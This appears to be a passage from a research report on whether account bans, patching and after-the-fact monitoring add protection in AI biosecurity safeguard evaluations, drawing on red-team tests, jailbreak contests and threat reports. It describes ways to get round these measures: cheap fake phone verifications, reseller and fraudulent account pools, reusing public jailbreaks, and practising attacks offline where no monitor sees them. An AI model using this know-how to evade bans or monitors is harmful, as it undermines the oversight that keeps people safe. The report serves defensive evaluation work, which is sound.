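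#### Accounts held at the same time

Adding the hours also assumes that an attacker does one thing after another. When steps happen at the same time, researchers who study attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker must complete, count only the longest. In the bank robbery example in Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga's *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021), breaking in takes 1 unit of time, finding the key to the safe 0.5, getting the combination 1 and escaping 0.2. The robbers can look for the key and the combination at the same time, so the robbery takes 2.2 units, not the 2.7 they would need to do every step in turn. In *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021), however, the monetary costs of the steps add up whether an attacker takes them in sequence or in parallel.

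The time that account bans add depends largely on how much of the 5 hours per account is work and how much is waiting, because a person working alone has to fill in the forms one at a time but can wait for all twelve approvals at once. Suppose each account takes 1 hour of work and 4 hours of waiting. An attacker who applies for all twelve at the start, and attacks from an existing account in the meantime, adds only 12 hours of work to the 30 hours of attack. The total is 42 hours, less than half of what the formula gives, so the ban team should record working time and waiting time separately.

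Attackers do hold accounts in parallel, at least when they are well organised. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Anthropic also linked some accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which supports the idea that a developer can ban linked accounts together. The customers in these cases were rival AI companies. A lone novice with less than $30,000 couldn't build such a network but might be able to buy access through one.

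#### Accounts that cost money

The uplift model counts only time, so a developer has to decide how to treat money. Suppose a replacement account takes half an hour to get and costs $100. Leaving out the money gives a total of 36 hours, which is conservative because paying can only make things harder for the attacker. The developer could instead convert the money into time. At $20 an hour, $100 adds 5 hours per account, and the total for twelve accounts rises to 96 hours. This would be right for an attacker who has to earn the money first. For an attacker with savings, spending $1,200 on twelve accounts would use 4% of a $30,000 budget and add no time. It seems safer to leave money out of the hours and check separately whether the attacker could afford the accounts.

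The ban team also needs a realistic cash budget. Without one, it might spend 5 hours on something that attackers can buy in minutes.

#### Whether the same people are good at both

Because different people take part in the two evaluations, the developer can't see whether those who find jailbreaks quickly also replace accounts quickly. Suppose that half of attackers need 20 hours to get past the message-level safeguards, the other half need 40, and each attacker is banned 12 times. Half can replace an account in 30 minutes, and the others need 9.5 hours. A quarter of attackers finish within 26 hours if the two skills are unrelated, but half do if the same people are quick at both. The average total is 90 hours in either case, so adding up the averages would hide the difference. The developer could ask a few people to take part in both evaluations, or assume the worst case and pair the fastest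 times with each other.

### When a ban ends the attempt

The formula counts a ban only as time the attacker loses. It leaves out people who will give up after their first ban, and people who will never start because they have shown the company a passport and are afraid of prosecution. It also counts a police report as no more than the hours it takes to open another account.

Leaving out fear of prosecution is conservative, perhaps very conservative. If each of the 12 bans had a 10% chance of leading to an arrest, only 28% of attackers would get through all 12 without being arrested. In the uplift model, this would reduce the number of successful attempts rather than lengthen the evasion time. How well the threat deters attackers depends on whether they believe the company knows who they are, and someone using a bought account has less reason to worry.

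Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposes a test in which the red team fails if it is caught. Under the plan, users must submit something like a passport before they can use a model with strong biological knowledge. Human experts check the most suspicious conversations, and anyone they find seeking help with bioterrorism is permanently banned and referred to the FBI. The red team tries to get answers to a moderate number of varied bioterrorism requests, for example 50. The safeguards pass if the team can't do this without a very high probability of being caught.

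Monitoring doesn't have to be very good to catch an attacker who needs many answers. If an attacker needs 100 answers and each request has an independent 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Redwood Research acknowledges that with more than 200 attackers, one might still finish without being caught. It suggests that the company shut down access or greatly improve the monitoring once more than three investigations are open.

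The calculation assumes that the 5% applies independently to each request. An attacker who finds something that the monitors miss every time runs no more risk on the hundredth request than on the first, and Redwood Research says its approach would fail against a user who can consistently bypass the monitors. The calculation also assumes that a ban is final. In the worked example, the tester is caught 12 times, which Redwood Research would score as a clear success for the safeguards. But if an account takes half an hour to replace, those 12 bans delay the attacker by 6 hours. Being caught is a reasonable measure where identity checks are strong and the authorities follow up. For an ordinary consumer account, hours of delay are a better measure, since Redwood Research accepts that without KYC a company may not be able to ban people effectively.

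### Switching bans off without a penalty

A developer can also switch bans off and record nothing, as many real tests do. The hours of attack are then a lower bound on the evasion time as far as bans are concerned, however cheap accounts are and however carefully attackers behave. This holds as long as testers can use as many accounts at once as an attacker could, with equally clean histories, because trying several things at the same time could shorten the attack.

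The two-part method has no such guarantee. It counts strong enforcement in a developer's favor, but nearly every mistake in the ban component described above can make the total higher than the real protection. The exceptions are linked bans, fear of prosecution and money not counted in the hours, which all make the real protection stronger than the total.

Mixing the two methods would be worse than using either alone. Testers who face no penalty have no reason to avoid flags, so one might finish in 24 hours with 40 would-be bans in the log. The developer can safely report 24 hours and describe bans as an unmeasured margin. If it later adds 5 hours for each ban in the log, it gets 224 hours, far more than the 60 that the careful attacker in the example needs.

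## What does it cost a banned user to get back in?

The two replacement times in the worked example, 5 hours and half an hour, are made up. The real time depends on what a provider requires of new customers and how much of the service a ban blocks. No AI company appears to have published a ban evaluation, so any estimate has to draw on sign-up rules, market prices and reports of past misuse.

### What new customers have to show

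Most people can open an ordinary account without an identity document. Vendors sell fake phone verifications for OpenAI, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, so the company presumably asks at least some new users for a phone number.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, people who want certain products, features or models may need a physical government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several may lead to a block. In April 2025, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days (Singh, 2025), so someone who lost a verified organisation might have returned with the same passport three months later. Now they would probably need somebody else's ID. People who fail the check keep the access they already had, so it protects the restricted models but doesn't make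 the ordinary service any harder to access.

Anthropic checks identity in "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine integrity check. A privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 covers these checks. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* said the requirement applies to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic has flagged for possible violations. The State of AI, a secondary source, reports that the policy exempts business customers and customers of the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. The exemption can't cover every check, because Anthropic's help page also describes an identity check for organisations.

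Many Claude users face an identity check only after Anthropic has become suspicious of them. A team testing bans may therefore never have to show a passport if it opens twelve accounts and does nothing suspicious with them. An attacker who goes straight back to asking about pathogens may have to show one for each new account. The team would then underestimate how long a ban delays the attacker. To get a realistic figure, it has to use its new accounts as an attacker would.

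### How much a ban closes off

Many people use a model through another company's application. The AI company's customer is then the application's developer, and the AI company may not be able to tell one end user from another. OpenAI therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. Each user's code stays the same across requests.

OpenAI says it currently uses several levels of response to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's identifier and currently has no way to unblock it. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days.

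| What the company blocks | What the user needs in order to continue |
|---|---|
| One answer | Another request |
| An end-user identifier | A new account with the same application, or a different application |
| An account with the AI company | A new account, and an identity document if the company asks for one |
| A whole organisation | A new organisation account, or access through someone else's |

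OpenAI tells developers that blocks on identifiers work only if they stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The time it takes to get back in therefore depends on the application's sign-up rules. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests but doesn't mandate requiring a login, perhaps linked to an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. For visitors who aren't logged in, developers can send a session ID, which identifies a visit rather than a person. Anthropic leaves similar choices to its customers. Its *API Safeguards Tools* asks them to consider requiring sign-up and assigning user IDs, and to warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules.

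A ban evaluation of ChatGPT's own sign-up process is therefore poor evidence about an application that runs on the same model. If OpenAI wanted a single conservative figure for all the ways of reaching a model, it would have to use the application with the weakest sign-up rules, or assume that bans add no time there. Developers have a commercial reason to keep abusers out, because their whole organisation could lose access. This threat probably works well for a large company with paying customers, but it can't work when the operator makes its money from people the AI company has banned.

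The tester in the worked example needed 30 hours of attack, which is less than four eight-hour days. An attacker with an organisation account could do that much work within the seven-day period, before losing access, unless OpenAI acted on an identifier or an individual account sooner.

### What a phone verification costs

The best price data come from University of Cambridge researchers who track the market for fake phone verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced their index and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors and collect daily prices and stock levels from a few of the largest, so their figures are far more recent than the 2013 and 2014 prices that Maleki and colleagues used.

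The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Identity rules may therefore raise prices many times over and still leave them below $5. Prices also vary by platform, from about $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

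When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a successful verification at the average US price costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second. The twelve replacement accounts in the worked example would then cost between $3.50 and $15. At the Japanese price and the lower success rate, they would cost about $282, which is still less than 1% of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

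A phone verification is only one part of a working account. The buyer may also need a payment card, and the provider may recognise the returning user and close the new account within minutes. The Facebook success rates may not apply to OpenAI, and the published averages include no separate price for OpenAI or Claude. Still, the prices show that a phone check alone adds almost nothing to an attacker's costs.

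### Groups with thousands of accounts

Threat reports give a better idea of what happens after a ban, and the most useful case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In May, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Some of the work aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic says the people in its biology cases are working scientists, and it doesn't claim that they meant harm. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partner companies.

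This case is about as close as public evidence comes to a measured return time. "Within days" could be much longer than the 5 hours in the worked example, but Anthropic doesn't report how much of that time was work and how much waiting. Anthropic had also disrupted the networks, so the operator had more to rebuild than someone who loses a single account, but also had experience that a novice would lack. I wouldn't use the case to choose a number of hours for the formula.

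Larger groups may lose almost no time because they already have replacement accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using two main pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities. Anthropic says that when it banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted" to the second. At the average US price, phone verifications for 5,000 accounts would cost about $1,300.

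Anthropic's figures for several such campaigns let us roughly calculate how much use each group got out of an account. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Group, according to Anthropic | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reported February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |
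| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

The first row comes from allegations Anthropic made in February against three companies. None of the companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

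Even the lowest average, 56 exchanges, comes close to the 60 answers the attacker in the worked example needs. But these groups mostly wanted help with coding and reasoning, which wouldn't trigger a classifier for biological weapons. Someone asking how to make a pathogen would be flagged much faster. The averages also combine accounts that Anthropic may have banned on the first day with others that lasted throughout.

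### How long misuse goes on before a ban

In the published cases, bans came after days to weeks of use. In the September report, Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on stronger models had confined this person to Anthropic's weakest class of models, so the delay in banning them did less damage than it might have.

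Another account exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed this work because it was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. But the case shows that if Anthropic takes days to ban an account, a customer can finish a short task like this one first.

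Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening an account. Criminals used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Identity checks at sign-up can't stop this, because the legitimate customer has already passed them. The company can revoke a key once it knows about the theft, but how long the thief takes to find another doesn't depend on the sign-up rules that a ban evaluation tests.

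OpenAI publishes less about timing. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts without saying how many accounts they contained or how long they had been active. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a likely Russian influence operation that returned after earlier enforcement, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, has had repeat offenders.

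These detection times may not be typical, since Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Such a report is unlikely to include someone who lost an account after three crude requests, or someone who hasn't been caught.

### One person with one account

A lone novice does not have another 5,000 accounts to switch to after a ban. The first ban may surprise them, and they then have to work out which details the company will recognise. If access requires a passport, they have to use someone else's or buy access from a person who has already passed the check. This takes time and involves a further crime, and anyone else who learns of the plan could report it.

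Resellers reduce these difficulties because a ban may only briefly interrupt their customers' access, even if the reseller has to spend hours on each account. But a novice attacker can't easily tell which resellers are honest. Anthropic describes one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

People also have spare accounts for ordinary reasons. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team that used Claude to write software for military drones, and the team used eight of them only for unrelated work. If a novice already has a second account, or a housemate has one, replacing the first banned account may take no time. Later bans would show how hard it is for the novice to get back in.

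### Do bans work?

Sceptics expect banned users to use several accounts, while developers reply that bans are a real obstacle. The published cases mostly support the sceptics when the attackers are organised groups with ordinary accounts. The developers have a better argument when a novice must show an identity document before the model will help with anything dangerous, but they have no direct measurement to support it.

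The strongest evidence for restricting access in advance comes from models that the public can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, although it has caught many attempts to copy its generally available models. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. These facts suggest that access limits can hold against determined people, but they don't show how long a banned novice would need to pass an identity check. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, so it doesn't seem to expect bans and classifiers to be enough for those capabilities.

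The number of bans doesn't settle the dispute either. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company may have become much better at catching abusers, or the same abusers may be opening many more accounts, since a group that replaces each lost account adds to the total every time it is caught. Few banned users get back in through appeals. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the number it imposed. That was 11% of all appeals, up from 3% a year earlier, which may mean that it is now banning more people by mistake.

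A ban can also stop someone from misusing one company's model without making the public safer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In Anthropic's safety case, this would count as a success because Claude no longer adds to the risk, but the public is safer only if the other model is less capable or better protected.

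No published study seems to have given ordinary people a banned AI account and timed their return, or followed them through repeated bans. Nor has anyone published the share of banned users who give up. Until such data exist, the cautious assumption is that replacing an ordinary account takes very little time. A developer that claims it takes much longer needs its own evidence. AI companies could start by counting in their own records how often they link a new account to someone they have already banned, and how many days passed between the ban and the new account. They would miss everyone who came back unrecognised, so the true rate of return would be higher than the one they found.

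## What do tests with account bans switched off show?

We have no measurements of how quickly banned users return, so most of the public evidence about bans comes from red-team tests that ran with bans switched off. The best documented is UK AISI's 2025 testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. The testers kept their accounts no matter how often OpenAI's monitors flagged them, and OpenAI inferred from the number of flags that it would have banned a real attacker.

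### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a collaboration that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This decision activated the safeguards.

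OpenAI gave UK AISI a lot of help in its search for universal jailbreaks. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so they could find out why an attack failed. They also had OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and "helpful-only" models with some of the guardrails removed. OpenAI disabled account bans, and at times other safeguards, so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately.

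OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of these advantages. Most of them make the test more conservative, because someone who can read the monitor's reasoning should need fewer attempts than someone who has to guess. Access to prototypes may not, because the version OpenAI later releases may be easier to evade.

UK AISI and OpenAI talked about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, which produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. Some reports described configuration faults that let harmful content avoid moderation altogether. VentureBeat, reporting on the ChatGPT Agent system card, counts seven universal exploits that red teams found before launch.

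OpenAI reports that, towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the full set of safeguards took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. It concludes that its monitoring would probably flag anyone who tried to develop such an attack, and that the person would eventually lose their account.

This is OpenAI's own account, including its report that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomes the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published, so it presumably doesn't object to how OpenAI describes the work. But OpenAI had an interest in making its product look safe, and it doesn't say how many flags the attacks raised, how many hours they took or how many flags lead to a ban.

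### Would OpenAI have banned a real attacker?

Without those figures, "a large number" of flags could mean very different amounts of protection. Suppose an attack sets off 400 flags during development. If OpenAI closes an account after 20 flags and each replacement takes 5 hours, the attacker loses 20 accounts and is delayed by 100 hours. If it closes an account after 200 flags and each replacement takes half an hour, the attacker loses 2 accounts and is delayed by one hour. OpenAI's prediction of a ban would be correct in both cases.

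A real attacker might also set off a different number of flags than UK AISI's testers did. The testers had no accounts to lose, so they probably set off more than a careful attacker would. But they could see the monitor's reasoning, and an attacker who couldn't see it would make more failed attempts. It isn't clear which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by giving a second team ordinary access and a time penalty each time it would have been banned.

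The timing of a ban also matters, because an attacker who loses an account keeps what they have learned. If OpenAI closes the account on the third day of a ten-day search, the attacker has to find a new one before continuing. If it closes the account on the eleventh day, the search is already finished, and the attacker needs a new account only to use the result. The second case is realistic, because the bans described in threat reports often came after days or weeks of use.

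Still, bans could make some attacks much harder. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack defeated deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took months of research and ran on accounts exempt from bans. It used about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. These low costs depend on the exemption. If a provider closed an account after every 1,000 queries, the longer run would use up 800 accounts, and replacing them would take 400 hours even at half an hour each. Bans would do much less to hinder an attacker who needs only a few dozen queries.

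### The contest on Anthropic's classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long contest in which anyone could try to get a version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. People often cite the contest as evidence of how hard Anthropic's classifiers are to evade. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

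Anthropic doesn't say whether the entrants faced bans, but they probably didn't. It lists two ways in which the contest was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't respond to attacks during the contest. In the real world, it says, it could for example investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. The average entrant had almost 900 exchanges with the system, and it would be hard to run a jailbreaking contest if the organisers removed people for trying.

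Account bans were probably also switched off in an earlier test with invited participants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) count a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and 3 blocks by the classifiers, which would be an odd definition if a few blocks could end someone's participation. The 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Sharma, Tong and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours.

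#### How long one person needed

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four people who answered every question in the contest needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. That is four to six days for an attacker working eight hours a day. The contest's 3,700 hours is the total for all participants, so it doesn't show how long one attacker would need to evade the safeguards.

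This average leaves out everyone who failed. All 339 entrants counted had got past the classifiers on the first question, but only 1.2% of them finished all the questions. The rest would have needed more time than they spent, if they could have finished at all. Fifty hours is therefore a reasonable figure for a skilled, persistent attacker who succeeds, but most novices would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak themselves.

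Experts can be faster. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that a jailbreak takes 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but every system tested was still vulnerable. When a jailbreak takes so little time, bans could provide most of the protection. Six bans would lengthen a 7-hour jailbreak to 37 hours if each added 5 hours, but to only 10 hours if each added half an hour.

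The contest may have overstated the protection in Anthropic's products, even though it did not ban accounts. The production classifiers were smaller than those in the contest, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges that they might be less robust as a result.

#### Later tests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the next generation of tests, in which participants spent more than 1,700 hours without getting answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Anthropic also keeps a bounty programme open, which gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current live classifiers and pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Using the live classifiers avoids the problem of testing outdated ones, but Anthropic doesn't explain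 what happens to a participant who sets off too many flags.

One purpose of the bounty programme is to test how well Anthropic's monitoring identifies people who get past the defences, and Anthropic planned to run its slower monitoring classifiers on the bounty traffic to find out. From those records, it could work out when it would have banned each participant, without banning anyone. If it published the number of bans it would have made alongside the hours of attack, outsiders would learn much more than from either figure alone.

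Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers even closer access to its systems. Testers from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had prototype safeguards and internal documents, and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the testers' accounts could be banned, so its account of the work can't confirm what OpenAI reports about flags.

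### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

All these tests measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak. In the earlier worked example, an attacker who received a finished jailbreak avoided most of the work and all but one of the bans.

Anthropic thinks the most likely way for an attacker to get lasting help with a weapon is to find a publicly known universal jailbreak through an internet search. It considers attackers less likely to discover one independently or buy one on the black market. Bans hinder attackers most when they have to discover a jailbreak themselves, so OpenAI's finding about flags applies most strongly to a route that Anthropic considers less likely.

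Bans can still help indirectly, because fewer people will find and post a jailbreak if finding one means losing dozens of accounts. But once a single hobbyist posts one that works, nobody else has to search for it.

#### How reuse changes the risk

Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days. Suppose a fifth of attackers, the high end of that range, can reuse a jailbreak and the rest have to find their own. As in the earlier example, reuse takes 7 hours including one ban, and attackers are willing to work for 240 hours on average. Of the attempts that would have lasted long enough without safeguards, the table gives the share that still do.

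| Time needed to find a jailbreak | If everyone has to find one | If a fifth can reuse one | Share of the surviving attempts that involve reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | 68.7% | 74.4% | 26% |
| 900 hours | 2.4% | 21.3% | 91% |

Ignoring reuse makes little difference at 90 hours, but at 900 hours it makes the risk look nine times smaller than it is. Stronger enforcement against searching reduces the risk by a factor of 3.5 in this example, while a developer that assumed everyone starts from nothing would calculate a factor of 29. Almost all the remaining risk comes from people who don't start from nothing, so the 900 hours doesn't apply to them.

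The one-fifth share is only a rough guess. An attacker who has no jailbreak today can wait for one, which would raise the share, but the developer might patch it before the attacker has finished, which would lower the share again. A jailbreak that works for one day may not be enough for someone who needs advice over several weeks, though a well-prepared attacker could ask a lot of questions in a day.

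#### Reuse can take work

The 7-hour figure holds only if the jailbreak works on new questions with almost no extra effort, which wasn't true of the attacks in Anthropic's contest. Even after entrants had answered seven questions, the last one took at least another three hours of active work, and they had a grader to tell them when they had succeeded. If every new question took three hours, 60 answers would take 180 hours. That probably overstates the attacker's work, since practice should help and the last question may have been unusually hard. But the three hours suggest that even the winning jailbreak didn't meet Clymer and colleagues' strict definition, under which converting a new question takes trivial effort.

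The answers were also less complete. Anthropic scored them by the number of important technical details they contained. Added up over the eight questions, the average successful answer scored about 69% as high as an unprotected model's. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's. Entrants had no reason to keep improving an answer after it passed, so an attacker who needed the missing details might have got some of them by continuing.

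Both findings are good news for developers, but they are about imperfect jailbreaks found in a week. Someone with months to work can improve an attack before sharing it, and the people who receive it benefit too.

#### Practising where nobody can ban you

An attacker can also do much of the search for a working attack without using a live account. Anthropic gave government testers versions of its system that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easier version and then refine it. An outsider can't get those versions but could practise on a downloadable model, perhaps with a home-made classifier. Failed attempts there can't trigger flags or bans because no provider sees them.

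How much this helps depends on how often an attack that works on one system also works on another. Anthropic's published tests suggest that it often doesn't. When Anthropic tried 10,000 automatically generated attacks on a version of Claude without classifiers, 86% succeeded, but with classifiers only 4.4% did. Its safeguards report describes a test closer to this situation. Anthropic took attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early classifier system and tried them on its release candidate, which blocked 98.3% of them.

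The remaining 1.7% could still matter. If each attack had an independent 1.7% chance of working, a person trying them one after another would need about 59 attempts on average to get one answer. They might lose one or more accounts to bans along the way, but they would need far fewer than hundreds of thousands of queries. One answer isn't a universal jailbreak, though. Anthropic also already knew about these attacks, and ones it has never seen might carry over more often.

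### Which conclusions are conservative?

The hours testers needed are a conservative estimate of how long an attacker who has to find a jailbreak would need on live accounts, as long as the testers are at least as capable as the attacker and the deployed classifiers are at least as strong as the tested ones. OpenAI hasn't published the hours for UK AISI's work, so outsiders can't make this estimate from it. They can make one from Anthropic's 33 to 50 hours, but only for the contest's classifiers.

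Assuming that deployment offers more protection because the testers set off many flags is not conservative. OpenAI's statement that it would eventually ban the attacker is plausible and supports the claim that real attackers face an extra obstacle, but it doesn't show that the obstacle is large.

The hours and flags should not be applied to someone who reuses a finished jailbreak or has practised elsewhere. A developer could test this case separately by giving people with ordinary accounts a working jailbreak and having them try to get answers to questions its inventor never saw. The test should have bans switched on, or at least count the bans that would have been issued, because this attacker may face only one. Until a developer has that result, it is cautious to assume that reuse takes a few hours and that bans add no more than the time needed to replace one account.

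## Can patching and after-the-fact monitoring be tested before release?

Someone with a finished jailbreak can use it until the developer finds and blocks it. Bans barely slow this person down, so much of the protection depends on patching and on monitoring that looks for misuse across many requests. Both act hours or weeks after a request, so a red team that works for a few days before release may finish before either has any effect.

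### A patching test that runs faster than real time

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to test patching. If the test followed their hypothetical developer's 24-hour schedule, a tester who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could get every request on the list answered by the evening, before the first patch. They argue that a real novice couldn't benefit so quickly, because an attack also involves a lot of work that doesn't need the model. By the time the novice wanted more advice, the developer would have patched the jailbreak.

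The test therefore also requires the developer to patch every 24 hours or as soon as a tester has had N requests answered, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers that an attacker could benefit from in a day. In the safety case, N is 3, based on expert judgement.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, finding a universal jailbreak takes 5 hours, and using it takes almost no time. Suppose also that each patch completely removes the jailbreak, and that finding the next jailbreak takes another 5 hours.

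| Situation | Jailbreaks needed | Hours of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a patch after every 3 answers | 20 | 100 |
| Test with daily patches only | 1 | 5 |
| Deployment, attacker asks 3 questions a day | 20 | 100 |
| Deployment, attacker asks all 60 questions on the first day | 1 | 5 |

Clymer and colleagues call the extra patches a conservative change. This is confusing, because more patching makes the tested safeguards harder to evade, and in the example it raises the result from 5 hours to 100. A test with only daily patches would be far more conservative. They presumably mean that a real attacker would need at least 100 hours, which is true if attackers can't use more than three answers a day. A real attacker might even need slightly longer, since one who finds a jailbreak an hour before the daily update may get only one answer from it.

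### When three a day is too few

The cap is the number of answers a novice can use in a day, but an attacker can collect answers faster than that. An attacker who expects a patch tomorrow has good reason to ask everything today and save the answers. This doesn't work for questions that depend on what went wrong in the previous step. If the attacker can foresee half of the 60 questions, the first jailbreak provides 30 answers and the other 30 take ten more jailbreaks, so the search takes 55 hours instead of 100.

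The cap is unrealistic for automated cyber work. A program that looks for vulnerabilities can send requests day and night, with no laboratory work to slow it down, and each answer may reveal another flaw to exploit. At one request a minute, it makes 1,440 requests between daily patches, or 480 times the cap when N is 3. A test with that cap would make patching look protective when it provides almost no protection.

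The developer can fix this by choosing a different N for each kind of attack, as the paper's definition of N requires. With N at 1,440, the extra rule would almost never apply during a test with 60 requests, so patching would barely increase the evasion time. That would be the correct result for an attacker who can finish within a day.

An error in the cap also affects the uplift model, which assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain nothing from making more. If the true number is higher, the developer overestimates both the time lost to patches and the time the attacker would have needed without safeguards.

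### Jailbreaks that the developer never notices

During the test, the developer learns of every success because testers submit their answers for grading. Real attackers don't, and those who keep a jailbreak private also avoid the internet posts, bounties and black markets that the hypothetical developer monitors. Only the output classifiers could then detect the jailbreak, and if it works, it has already evaded them at their blocking threshold. A more sensitive scan afterwards might still catch it.

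The paper doesn't specify whether the developer patches every graded success in the test or only those that the live system would have caught. If it patches every success, the test can badly overstate the protection. Suppose the attacker in the example asks three questions a day for 20 days, and the live system has a 20% chance each day of noticing the jailbreak. In deployment, the attacker needs 4.8 jailbreaks on average and searches for 24 hours, compared with 20 jailbreaks and 100 hours in a test that patches every success. If attackers are willing to work for 240 hours on average, as in the earlier examples, having to search for 100 hours would stop 34% of the attempts that would otherwise have lasted long enough, while having to search for 24 hours would stop only 10%.

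A developer can avoid this by hiding the graders' results from the people who write the patches, who would see only what the live system logs. The developer would record which successful attacks they found and how long it took. The share they missed would itself be worth publishing.

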